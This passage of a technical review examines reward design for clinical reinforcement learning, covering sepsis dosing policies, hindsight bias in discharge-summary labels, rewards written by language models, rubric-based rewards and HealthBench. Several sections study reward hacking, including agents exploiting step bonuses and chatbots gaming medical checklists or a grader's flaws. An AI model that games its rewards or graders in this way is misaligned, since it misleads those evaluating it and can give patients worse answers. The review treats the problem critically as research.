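Patients whose doctors agreed with the CN-PR policy recovered faster, and agreement was linked to survival about as strongly as it was for the survival reward. Tan and colleagues call these results associations, and the last row is a good reason for that caution. Disagreeing with random doses, which contain no advice, was associated with an earlier end to shock (p < 0.001 in the regression).

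The likely cause is how the distance works. With five dose levels from 0 to 4, a random dose is on average 2 levels away from no treatment and 1.2 levels away from the middle dose. Doctors mostly gave low doses, so many of the patients furthest from the random policy were those who received least, and they were probably less ill. (Patients on the maximum are just as far away, which may be why the fluid figure goes up.)

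The same mechanism can make a policy that recommends little treatment look better than it is, as Gottesman and colleagues showed with their curve for never treating anyone. CN-PR's policy favours minimal treatment for milder cases, so this may explain part of its lead. Adjusting for a patient's initial condition doesn't help when the patient deteriorates on the second day, gets more drugs and then does badly. The result for fluid is almost automatic, because departing from a policy that recommends little fluid usually means giving more.

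*On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) compared two policies for dosing sedatives and painkillers, both of which agreed well with doctors overall. Closer agreement with the policy that tended to prescribe lower doses was associated with lower mortality, while closer agreement with the other was associated with higher mortality.

Tan and colleagues also argue that CN-PR's advantage can't come only from giving feedback at every step, since the NEWS2 reward does that too. But the NEWS2 reward is a weak baseline. It subtracts the NEWS2 score, divided by 20, at every step, with a final −1 for death and 0 for survival. Like the penalty on the level of the SOFA score, it can rank survival after a long illness below an early death. A fairer comparison would use NEWS2 as a potential for shaping a survival reward.

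### Hindsight in the labels

Doctors write discharge summaries after they know how the stay ended, which makes the summaries well suited to judging the outcome. But the scoring scheme also covers treatment, and judgements of treatment are known to shift with the outcome. A score of 5 requires timely and effective management of sepsis, and a score of 1 requires a death with "potentially modifiable elements".

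Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, gave 62 supervisors of trainee doctors six case descriptions. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last paragraph, so the trainee's reasoning, including an oversight, was identical. The average mark was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the average was a pass or a fail depending on the patient's outcome. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care*, 191 doctors rated care lower after a bad outcome in three of four cases. The exception was a case the researchers had designed as excellent care.

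Hindsight also biases people in favour of a treatment. Redelmeier and Shafir (2024), in *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions*, surveyed 1,497 patients and 100 clinicians and found them more willing to continue a dubious treatment if a slight improvement had followed it, even though the improvement could have been a coincidence. A summary might well say that a patient "responded to" fluids merely because the patient improved afterwards.

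Pure luck would matter less, because it averages out over thousands of patients, but a consistent tendency to describe the same care more harshly after a death pulls the scores towards the outcome. A reward learned from those scores then resembles the survival reward more closely, which defeats the purpose of reading the summaries. The high kappa is not evidence against this bias, because the clinicians read the same summaries and knew the same endings.

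One test would be to have the model score notes written during the stay, before anyone knew the outcome, and see how much the scores change. Tan and colleagues suggest using such notes in future, but to learn rewards that vary over time.

### Whether comparisons determine the step rewards

Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of complete courses determine the reward for every step that can occur, except for a potential-based term. This term's potential is the same in all starting states, and adding it does not change which policies are optimal.

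The proof assumes that judges make mistakes at the rates given by the Bradley-Terry formula. If a judge prefers A to B 95% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, we can infer that the gap between A and B is much larger than the gap between B and C. If the judge never errs, we learn only the order. CN-PR's labels also give only the order, because a course scored 5 always ranks above one scored 4.

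A ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between treatments when some are risky. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal chances. Whatever the size of the win, the ranking is win, safe, lose, but the gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. Similarly, suppose an operation leads either to a good recovery (5) or to sudden death (1), while drugs reliably give a partial recovery (4). If we know only that 5 beats 4 and 4 beats 1, we can't tell how likely success must be for the operation to be the better choice.

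CN-PR fills the gap with margins that grow evenly with the score. Taken literally, equal spacing favours the operation once its chance of success exceeds 75%, but many patients would refuse a one-in-four risk of death to improve from partial to good recovery. Equal spacing also makes the difference between two kinds of death as large as the difference between a near-terminal state and partial recovery. The numbering of the scores is therefore still a hand-picked reward.

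The overall level of the reward is another difficulty. Knox and colleagues point out that when the compared clips have equal length, adding a constant to every step changes no comparison. It can still change which policy is best if a course can end early, as the bonus for stable patients did. CN-PR compares courses of different lengths, so a constant does affect its comparisons. An extra 0.1 per step adds 1.8 to an 18-step course and 0.6 to a 6-step one. But if early deaths make short courses score badly, the network can fit this pattern by giving every step a small reward, whatever happens in it. CN-PR adds no separate reward for survival, so the level also determines whether an early death forfeits rewards or avoids penalties.

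After training, the team applies tanh to each step's reward, which preserves the ranking of single steps but not always that of whole courses. Ignoring the scaling constant, a course with step rewards of 3, 0 and 0 totals 3, while one with 0.9 at each of three steps totals 2.7. After tanh, the totals are 1.0 and 2.1, so the ranking reverses. The policy may therefore learn from a reward that ranks some patients differently from the comparisons used to train that reward.

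Knox and colleagues propose replacing the total reward with regret, added up over the decisions in one course:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

If the best dose has a Q-value of 42 and the doctor gives one worth 40, the regret is 2, whether the patient lives or dies. Unlimited comparisons based on regret provably lead to a reward whose best policies are the right ones, even if the judges never err. In a simple delivery game, regret also predicted people's real preferences better than total reward did. For sepsis, however, judges would have to recognise good decisions, and nobody has settled what good dosing is. They would probably fall back on common practice, and the method would then share the main weakness of inverse reinforcement learning.

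### Asking clinicians and patients

Another way to avoid hindsight is to hide from clinicians which treatment led to each outcome. Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, would show clinicians two outcome profiles for a Parkinson's patient and ask which is better. Each profile has 13 items, such as tremor, sleep and hallucinations, and the clinician also sees the patient's sex, age group and years of illness. Separate patient records then show how often each drug leads to each profile. The method recommends a drug if its outcome would be preferred in more than half of the pairs that compare it with the other drug's outcome.

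This separates a question of values from a question of fact. CN-PR mixes the two because it learns from scored courses and doses at once. Confounding in the records can still bias estimates, but it no longer distorts what counts as a good outcome. Since clinicians' time is scarce, the method picks the pair whose comparison should most reduce uncertainty about the treatment choice. On partly simulated data, it was more accurate than existing methods and needed no more questions. So far it covers only a single choice between two drugs. A sepsis version could use the learned preferences as a final reward, with potentials for the steps in between.

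The answers also depend on who is asked. Finer, Pulia and colleagues (2025), in *A desirability of outcome ranking for adults with non-severe community-acquired pneumonia*, had 25 physicians and 20 hospital patients rank nine possible courses of pneumonia. The two groups differed significantly on seven. Patients minded nausea and a bowel infection caused by antibiotics more than physicians did, and three patients ranked death as better than some other outcome. According to *Expanding the use and interpretation of patient-centric cardiovascular clinical trial endpoints*, most trials that compare patients pair by pair still let clinicians set the ranking. *Cultivating Patient Preferences in ALS Clinical Trials* describes an alternative that decides each comparison by patients' own ranking of the functions ALS takes away as it gradually paralyses the body. CN-PR learns its reward from discharge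 summaries, which contain the doctor's view, so the reward doesn't reflect the preference of a patient who would rather risk death than live on dialysis.

Comparisons could also come from doctors' daily work. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose that each time a doctor overrides a program's advice, the override be treated as a preference for one action over another in that patient's state. Such a comparison concerns a single decision, so credit does not have to be divided among all the decisions in a patient's stay. But doctors override advice for many reasons, including lack of time, local rules and unfamiliarity with a drug. If 35 of 50 family doctors decline to start a heart failure drug because they have never prescribed it, a program that ignores their reason will learn to treat the drug as a poor choice.

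Singh and colleagues therefore multiply the difference in reward by a factor that grows with the doctor's skill in that area. When two actions differ by 1 point, a doctor with a factor of 2 is expected to choose the better one 88% of the time, and a doctor with a factor of 0.2 only 55%, so an unskilled doctor's override changes the inferred reward very little. The program has to infer both skill and reward from the same overrides, and it could mistake a skilled doctor's well-founded disagreement for a lack of skill. The proposal has no published test yet.

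## Rewards written by language models

CN-PR uses a language model only to score finished courses of treatment, and a neural network then works out the reward for each step. A language model can also write the reward directly, either as program code or as a checklist for grading answers. Researchers can then generate dozens of candidate rewards faster than they could tune one by hand, but they still need a way to tell which ones are good.

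### Writing, training and revising

Two methods from 2023 set the pattern for reward code. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, wanted to automate the usual trial and error. They cite a survey by Booth and colleagues in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards that way, and 89% said their rewards were not the best possible. Eureka works in a loop:

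1. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code without any reward. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. The software trains a policy on each reward in simulation and scores it with a fixed measure of success, such as whether a robot hand turned an object as required.
3. The software summarises in text how each reward term and the success score changed during training.
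4. GPT-4 receives the best reward with its summary and writes 16 new versions.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each and generated 400 candidate rewards in total. The resulting rewards performed at least as well as expert-written ones on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks.

In one printed example, GPT-4 revised a reward for turning an object. It replaced a term that grew with the distance between the fingertips and the object with one that shrinks as the distance grows, which makes more sense. It also added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. As printed, however, this penalty is largest just above the speed limit and almost disappears at higher speeds. The search selects rewards by the trained hand's success, so an odd line of code can remain if it does no harm in simulation.

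*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses human comments. GPT-4 writes a reward from a one-sentence goal and a compact description of the simulator. After training, a user watches videos of the robot and says what is wrong, which requires no programming knowledge. For example, a four-legged robot told to lie down did so the wrong way up, and one comment fixed the problem. In a cube-stacking task, fewer than three rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100%. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones or better.

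Neither method requires the potential-based form, so a generated reward can change which policy is best. This is tolerable in a simulator, because the success score or the person watching can expose a bad reward before anyone uses the policy.

Researchers can't test 400 policies on sepsis patients to find a good reward. They could replace the success score with an off-policy estimate, but the search would then favour policies whose estimates are too high by chance. Suppose 16 policies are equally good and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The policy with the highest estimate will appear almost 9 points better than it is, on average, and the next round of rewards will start from it. Clinicians could comment on the recommended doses, but they couldn't see how those doses affect a patient.

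### How generated rewards fail

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes in such rewards. They trained a program to find keys, open doors and reach goals in small grid worlds. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, wrote a separate reward for each of ten training runs. In a second version of the experiment, it could revise the reward up to three times after short test runs. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts at the end of training.

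| Task | No shaping | Generated once | Generated and revised | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8 × 8 grid | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| Key, door and box | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| Gap in a strip of lava | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| Four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

In the last two tasks, the program did better without any shaping. In the first, the average was 58.3%, but the standard deviation was 47 points. To find the cause, the team trained on five of the generated rewards, with five random starts each. The choice of reward explained about 96% of the variation in success (95% interval 66% to 100%), and the random start explained almost none. The result of a study that trains on only one generated reward may therefore depend more on that reward than on the method.

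Two mistakes were common. In the first, which Wang and colleagues call *reward flooding*, small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for reaching the goal. One reward function gave 0.02 points for each step forward. Reaching the goal gives at most 1 point in these grids, so 50 steps forward are worth as much, and the program walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. The simulated bicycle's reward had the same flaw. The second mistake was misreading the simulator, for instance by using the wrong number for an action. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to matter.

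The revision step flags flooding when the average reward is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeed, and it then sends the language model a warning along with its old code. This worked badly for simulated running robots, whose tasks have no pass mark. The software recorded their success as zero, which triggered the warning in every round, and the model removed useful reward terms. For a one-legged hopping robot, training longer on the standard reward gave a return of 882, compared with 525 for the revised reward with the same total number of attempts.

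Much of the benefit of revision came from better instructions. The revision prompt included a list of common failures, and without the list and the warnings, success fell to 68.6% in the first task and 11.5% in the corridor. Wang and colleagues then gave the models the list and a full description of the simulator from the start. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences between first drafts and revised rewards was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Stronger models also wrote better first drafts. In the corridor, first drafts by Claude Opus 5 led to 84.2% success, compared with 52.1% for Haiku.

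A hospital can adopt the better instructions but not the alarm, because the alarm's rule compares the reward with real success, and the hospital's records show real success only under the treatment its doctors gave.

### A reward written for hospital records

In *medR* (2026), Qianyi Xu and colleagues aim to generate and select a reward without trying out the policy. They first choose measurements. For each candidate, software calculates the average, the spread, how often it is missing, and its correlation with death and with treatment. Given these figures, a language model picks seven measurements as the most important, with a one-sentence reason for each. This is repeated several times, the software keeps measurements chosen in at least 60% of the rounds, and clinicians check the result.

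For sepsis, the vote selected SOFA, lactate, base excess (a measure of acidity in the blood), urine output, blood pressure and heart rate. The prompt included an instruction to leave out measurements that directly reflect treatment, to prevent *reward hacking* (earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose). SOFA was still selected in all three of the paper's tasks, although one of its components depends on the vasopressor dose.

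The language model then writes code for a reward of this form:

$$R = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(s_t, t) - \lambda\, C(a_t), \qquad \Phi(s_t,t) = \delta(t) \sum_f \omega_f\, S_f\, U_f$$

For each measurement $f$, $S_f$ scores how healthy the value is, $U_f$ lowers the score if the reading is old, and $\omega_f$ is a weight. The factor $\delta(t)$ shrinks the whole potential as time passes, and $C(a_t)$ is a penalty for treatment. In the sample sepsis code, a mean blood pressure of 75 mmHg scores 1, and 57 mmHg scores 0.61. A six-hour-old reading counts for 37% of a fresh one, and the potential halves every 48 hours. The penalty for the highest dose of either drug is 0.25 per hour.

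One advantage of this approach is that it produces readable code, which anyone can check. As printed, the sample functions for sepsis and dialysis each use a quantity that they never define, so neither would run. The team presumably trained on working versions.

### Choosing among twenty rewards

The language model writes 20 candidates for each disease, and Xu and colleagues compare them using three "fitness" scores. Each is a correlation, across recorded patients, between the total reward and something the reward ought to track:

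- **Survival:** one point for surviving, plus the share of hours in which the SOFA score stays close to its level at admission.
- **Confidence:** how recent the measurements are.
- **Competence:** how much the patient's measurements improve, minus a charge for the doses given.

An algorithm discards a candidate reward if another is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. From the rest, it picks the one closest to an ideal reward that has the best value on each score.

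The survival score's formula oddly uses the absolute change in SOFA, so a patient who improves from 12 to 6 gets no more credit for those hours than one who worsens from 12 to 18. The other two scores favour medR because they measure whether the reward discounts old measurements and penalises treatment, which the prompt tells the model to do. The older clinical rewards were written without those instructions. A high score therefore shows that the model followed the prompt, which is useful for choosing among its drafts but is weak evidence that the chosen reward is better than a clinician's.

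### Three tasks and a borrowed yardstick

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 7,501 sepsis patients, 2,168 patients on ventilators and 857 patients on continuous dialysis. Every hour, the programs chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, one of 18 combinations of ventilator settings, or a dialysis flow rate of up to 60 mL per kilogram per hour. All of them learned offline, with BCQ for sepsis and ventilation and a related cautious method for dialysis.

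For comparison, the team trained policies on a reward of ±100 based only on survival, on step-by-step clinical measures such as SOFA, and on both. In another version, a language model read each patient's whole course, including the outcome, and spread a total of +15 or −15 over the steps it picked as decisive. In the last, a language model wrote the reward code in one attempt without medR's instructions. The table shows weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimates with 95% intervals.

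| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (doctors' decisions) | −54.5 (−55.5 to −53.5) | −56.9 (−57.3 to −56.6) | −87.6 (−92.5 to −82.8) |
| Survival only | −45.3 (−46.5 to −44.0) | −31.1 (−32.9 to −29.2) | −35.0 (−51.3 to −17.4) |
| Clinical measures | −13.1 (−14.0 to −12.2) | −25.0 (−26.5 to −23.6) | −39.0 (−51.8 to −26.1) |
| Survival and clinical measures | −17.7 (−18.9 to −16.6) | −24.3 (−25.6 to −23.2) | −35.6 (−51.8 to −19.9) |
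| ±15 spread by a language model | −17.9 (−18.9 to −17.1) | −20.7 (−22.9 to −18.8) | −39.0 (−52.6 to −25.3) |
| One-attempt code, GPT-5 | −28.7 (−31.1 to −25.8) | −22.0 (−24.7 to −19.3) | −39.9 (−53.4 to −26.4) |
| One-attempt code, Qwen3-Max | −15.2 (−15.8 to −14.5) | −24.1 (−27.0 to −22.0) | −41.2 (−53.8 to −28.0) |
| medR, GPT-OSS-20B | −12.4 (−13.2 to −11.6) | −18.4 (−20.1 to −16.7) | −39.5 (−52.4 to −26.6) |
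| medR, GPT-4 | −12.4 (−13.1 to −11.6) | −19.0 (−20.8 to −17.1) | −34.7 (−52.7 to −16.5) |

medR has the highest estimate in each column, but the lead is often small. In dialysis, it is ahead of the survival reward by 0.2 points, while both intervals are more than 30 points wide and the intervals of all eight trained policies overlap. That is unsurprising, because the team kept a tenth of the patients for testing policies, which leaves about 86 for dialysis. In sepsis, the medR intervals overlap with the one for the clinical measures, which here means a reward based on SOFA. The clearest result is that medR beats the survival reward in sepsis and ventilation.

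A bigger problem is that the policies' values don't measure survival. Xu and colleagues needed a common scale for policies trained on different rewards, so they scored them all with a reward generated by DeepSeek-R1, another language model. A value of −12.4 therefore shows how well a policy does by one language model's idea of good care, which may resemble another's. The paper puts medR's advantage over doctors in sepsis at 77.3%, but this percentage depends on where the scale has its zero. Adding 100 to every value would raise it to 93% without any change in the policies.

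Every trained policy also scores higher than the doctors on this metric, including policies trained on rewards that the team considers poor. It seems more likely that the metric or the WIS weights put the doctors at a disadvantage than that all eight rewards produced better care. Effective sample sizes would help to settle this, but the team doesn't report them. Scoring the same policies on 90-day survival would have been less precise but easier to interpret.

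The tests of medR's separate parts use the three fitness scores, so they do not evaluate the resulting treatment. The table shows two of the three tasks.

| Version | Sepsis: survival, confidence, competence | Ventilation: survival, confidence, competence |
|---|---|---|
| Full medR | 0.68, 0.57, 0.69 | 0.69, 0.82, 0.61 |
| Without choosing measurements | 0.61, 0.47, 0.55 | 0.65, 0.77, 0.55 |
| Without the potential difference | 0.44, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.41, 0.24, 0.49 |
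| Without the three-part instructions | 0.56, 0.54, 0.56 | 0.60, 0.74, 0.59 |

Removing the potential difference harms the results most, probably because a reward for the patient's level of health adds up over time, so the total mainly reflects the length of the stay. For dialysis, dropping the three-part instructions raises the confidence score from 0.66 to 0.70 but lowers the survival score from 0.60 to 0.52. The article is inconsistent about the survival score after removing the choice of measurements for dialysis, giving 0.40 in the text and 0.50 in the table.

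### What is left when medR's potentials cancel

medR uses the formula for potential-based shaping but has no base reward to protect. Xu and colleagues drop survival from the reward on purpose. They argue that strong patients may survive poor treatment and very ill ones may die despite good treatment, so the outcome is a noisy signal. The potentials still cancel, as the team shows in an appendix, and a course of $T$ steps has the discounted return

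$$G = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T, T) - \Phi(s_0, 0) - \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, C(a_t)$$

The starting potential is the same for every policy, so a policy can affect only the final potential and the cost of treatment along the way.

The paper claims that the time decay forces the program to stabilise patients early. Its sepsis records run from 24 hours before diagnosis to 48 hours after, so each has at most 72 hourly steps. The table applies the sample code's decay and the team's discount factor of 0.99 to four invented patients, and leaves out treatment costs. Health is the potential before time decay.

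| Course | Health at the end | Length in hours | Final term of the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable from hour 6, record ends at the cut-off | 0.8 | 72 | 0.14 |
| Stable from hour 60, record ends at the cut-off | 0.8 | 72 | 0.14 |
| Stable, leaves at hour 24 | 0.8 | 24 | 0.44 |
| Dies at hour 24 | 0.3 | 24 | 0.17 |

The first two patients get the same return, although one was ill for 54 hours longer. Early improvement earns more reward when it happens, but the decay cancels the extra reward while the patient stays stable. The claim holds only in the sense that a course ending early in good health has a higher return, as with the third patient. Even that incentive is unsafe because the reward doesn't distinguish discharge from death, so the fourth patient's early death scores higher than the first patient's recovery.

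The usual remedy is to set the final potential to zero, but here that would leave only the penalties for treatment, and the best policy would be never to treat anyone. The same problem arises in the paper's other theoretical argument, which describes medR as maximising the patient's improvement under a limit on treatment. The proof sums rewards over an infinite horizon, so if the potential is bounded, the improvement term equals $-\Phi(s_0, 0)$ under every policy and gives no reason to prefer one over another.

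Leaving the final potential in place helps little. In the sample code, the potential can't exceed 1, so after 72 hours even perfect health adds only 0.17 to the return. One hour of the highest vasopressor dose at the start reduces the return by 0.25, and three hours of the lowest dose reduce it by 0.19. Giving a patient three early hours of low-dose vasopressor would therefore lower the exact return even if the treatment made the difference between the worst possible condition and perfect health at the cut-off.

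The trained policies don't behave this way, probably because of how they were trained. BCQ rules out doses that doctors rarely gave in similar states, and the networks made only ten passes through the data. In sepsis, the policies matched the survivors' actual vasopressor level in about 78% of hours, whichever reward they had learned from. A program that has not yet learned the long-run consequences may also respond to the time decay as intended. A rise in health of 0.4 increases the potential by 0.37 at hour 6 but by only 0.22 at hour 40, and this difference affects the program's choices well before it learns that the credit will fade. If so, medR's good behaviour depends on incomplete training, and a better algorithm could make the policy worse.

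The generated potential, like Peng and colleagues' log-odds, could still be used to shape a survival reward. Any penalty for treatment would then belong in the base reward, and the designer would have to state how many hours of vasopressors are worth a given chance of survival. In medR, a constant in the generated code sets that trade-off.

### A checklist for each question

Language models also write rewards for other language models that answer medical questions. The model being trained can explore freely, because it can write thousands of answers without putting a patient at risk. These answers are harder to judge than maths answers, which are right or wrong, because a good medical answer may need a correct dose, a warning and a question about other illnesses.

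Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a checklist, or *rubric*, for each question. A language model sees the question and a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 items, each with a weight $w_j$. Another language model, the grader, decides whether an answer meets each item, which makes $c_j$ either 1 or 0. The reward is the share of the weight earned:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

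In training, the chatbot writes 16 answers to each question. The algorithm then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

In one of their examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for full correction, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer is about 150 mEq. The table shows how two invented answers score on the example's items, using the weights from the team's experiments. One calculates the full dose and recommends all of it. The other recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk but shows no calculation.

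| Item | Weight | Full dose, with calculation | Safe dose, no calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the correction is partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the calculation | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's own values | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | yes | no |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | no | yes |
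| **Reward** | 5.3 | 2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51 | 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49 |

The dangerous answer scores slightly higher. (A strict grader might reject its calculation because that item also mentions the adjusted dose, and its score would then be 0.38.) A weighted sum lets neat arithmetic offset an overdose, much as the hand-written sepsis reward let lactate offset SOFA. Gunjal and colleagues also picked the weights by hand, using 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls.

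In another version, the grader reads the whole checklist and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. This version did best overall, perhaps because the grader can give a low mark to an answer spoiled by one bad recommendation. However, nobody can tell how the grader weighed the items.

### HealthBench

Gunjal and colleagues tested their chatbots on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,000 checklist items written by doctors. OpenAI developed it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Some checklist items have negative points for harmful or unwanted content. The score is the sum of all points received, including negative ones, divided by the positive points available. If the items are worth 5, 3 and −4, an answer that meets the first and last gets (5 − 4) / 8, or 0.125.

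In one experiment, the team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on some of the HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10, no checklist | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated checklist, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist written by doctors | 34.8% |
| Generated checklist, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

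The generated checklists did about as well as the doctors' when the language model had a good answer to work from. Without one, their advantage over showing the grader a reference answer was 0.3 points, much less than the significant gain the paper describes. Other details of the checklist mattered less than one might expect. In a separate set of runs, removing the pitfall items left the score at 37.2%, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%.

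Commercial models have since scored much higher on a harder successor, HealthBench Professional. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that in spring 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, compared with 43.7 for answers written by physicians. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* ranking lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 66.0. These scores are for written answers, so a physician who gives a patient two correct sentences may score lower than a model that covers every graded item. The results still matter because more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026).

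### Answers that game the checklist

A checklist rewards only what its author thought of. An answer that meets all seven bicarbonate items but also gives the wrong dose of another drug still gets full marks, because no item covers that drug. A chatbot in training can also learn to mention everything that might be on the list, whether or not it helps the patient. HealthBench Professional discourages this by deducting 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000.

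Rewarding an answer for avoiding errors can encourage a model to say too little. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so a nearly empty answer can earn those points. Suppose a checklist has 8 points for useful content and 4 for avoiding a harmful claim. An empty answer gets 4 / 12 = 0.33. Under HealthBench's formula it gets 0, which seems better for training.

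*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines such problems in a small model trained on medical questions. All the patterns from the original questions appeared again on HealthBench, but more weakly. The paper links the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced checklists, in which 76.1% of items require something to be present and 22.5% require something to be absent. This fits the idea that checklists consisting almost entirely of things to include are easier to game. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) and *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also focus on the problem.

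A chatbot can also learn to exploit the grader's flaws. In the main experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both during training and in the final test. If the chatbot had learned a style that GPT-4o-mini overrates, its test score would have risen too. Using a different grader and having doctors review the answers blind would be a fairer test, especially for answers whose scores rose most during training.

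Potential-based shaping offers no protection here, because the checklist score is itself the base reward. Where part of an answer can be checked automatically, a designer can add that check to the reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of checklist methods, describes work in which combining checkable answers with checklists did better than using either alone. For the bicarbonate question, a simple program could read the recommended dose and give no reward if that dose is dangerously high, however good the rest of the answer is.

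## Weighing several treatment goals and testing policies under different rewards

A reward with several goals needs weights that set how much of one goal to give up for another. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* trains a policy to choose fluids and vasopressors around surgery. The reward is 15 points if the patient has no acute kidney injury within three days of the operation and −15 otherwise, minus 1.75 for every step with low blood pressure. Without discounting, preventing one kidney injury therefore counts as much as preventing about 17 steps of low blood pressure. A surgeon would probably find it hard to judge whether that number is too high or too low.

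Sometimes a weight comes from outside the study. *Optimal sequence of tests for the mediastinal staging*, a study of how to find out how far lung cancer has spread, values a quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health, or a longer time in poorer health) at €30,000, the estimated limit of what the Spanish public health system is willing to pay. At that price, a test that costs €1,500 more must add at least 0.05 of such a year, or about 18 days in full health, to be worth its cost.

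### Keeping the goals separate

A *vector reward* has one number per goal at each step, so a policy has a separate return for each goal.

| Policy | Survivors per 100 patients | Patients per 100 without serious side effects |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 |
| B | 70 | 80 |
| C | 78 | 55 |
| D | 75 | 50 |

Nobody should choose D, because C is better on both goals. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal, and choosing among them requires judging how much each goal matters.

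The usual method is to turn the vector into a single number with a weighted sum. With a weight of 0.8 on survival and 0.2 on side effects, A scores 80, B 72 and C 73.4. With equal weights, B scores highest, at 75. A and B tie at 73.3 when the survival weight is two thirds, while C scores 70.3. No weighting selects C. As Riachi and colleagues point out, some Pareto-optimal policies are not the best under any weighted sum.

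Whether this matters depends on whether the hospital would assign treatments by lottery. If it gave A to a random half of its patients and B to the other half, 80 would survive and 60 would have no serious side effects, which is better than C on both goals. Few hospitals would do this outside a trial, and without the lottery C is a reasonable compromise. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that weighted sums can recover every Pareto-optimal policy if the frontier is convex, meaning it has no dent like the one around C.

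Potential-based shaping also works with vector rewards. Adding a potential to one goal leaves the same policies Pareto-optimal, but it can't supply the weights.

### Ordering blood tests

*An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt, 2018) used a vector reward to decide when to order four blood tests: white cell count, lactate, creatinine and blood urea nitrogen. Too many tests cost money and can make patients anaemic, while too few can delay treatment. The study used 6,060 MIMIC-III admissions, 3,636 of them for training, and the program made a decision every hour. The reward for ordering a test had four components, all of which were zero if the program did not order it.

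| Part | Reward for ordering a test |
|---|---|
| Patient's state | 1 if the SOFA score has just risen by 2 or more |
| Treatment | 1 for each kind of treatment, such as vasopressors or dialysis, that follows in the next hour |
| Information | The gap between the forecast value and the last measured one, above a threshold |
| Cost | A penalty of 1 straight after the last test, 0.37 after six hours and 0.02 after a day |

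The program learned one Q-value per part. It recommends a test only if ordering has the higher Q-value on all four parts, after adding a slack $\varepsilon$ to each:

$$Q_d(s, \text{no test}) < Q_d(s, \text{test}) + \varepsilon_d \quad \text{for every part } d$$

Suppose ordering lactate is better by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 on the first three parts and worse by 0.4 on cost. With a cost slack of 0.5 the program orders the test, and with 0.3 it doesn't. In a weighted sum, enough information could make up for any cost, but under this rule a large enough loss on any one part rules out the test. The slack still sets how much cost is acceptable. Cheng and colleagues based it on current practice, choosing it so that the program recommended about as many tests as doctors had ordered in the training data. They also added a test at the end of any 24 hours without a recommendation.

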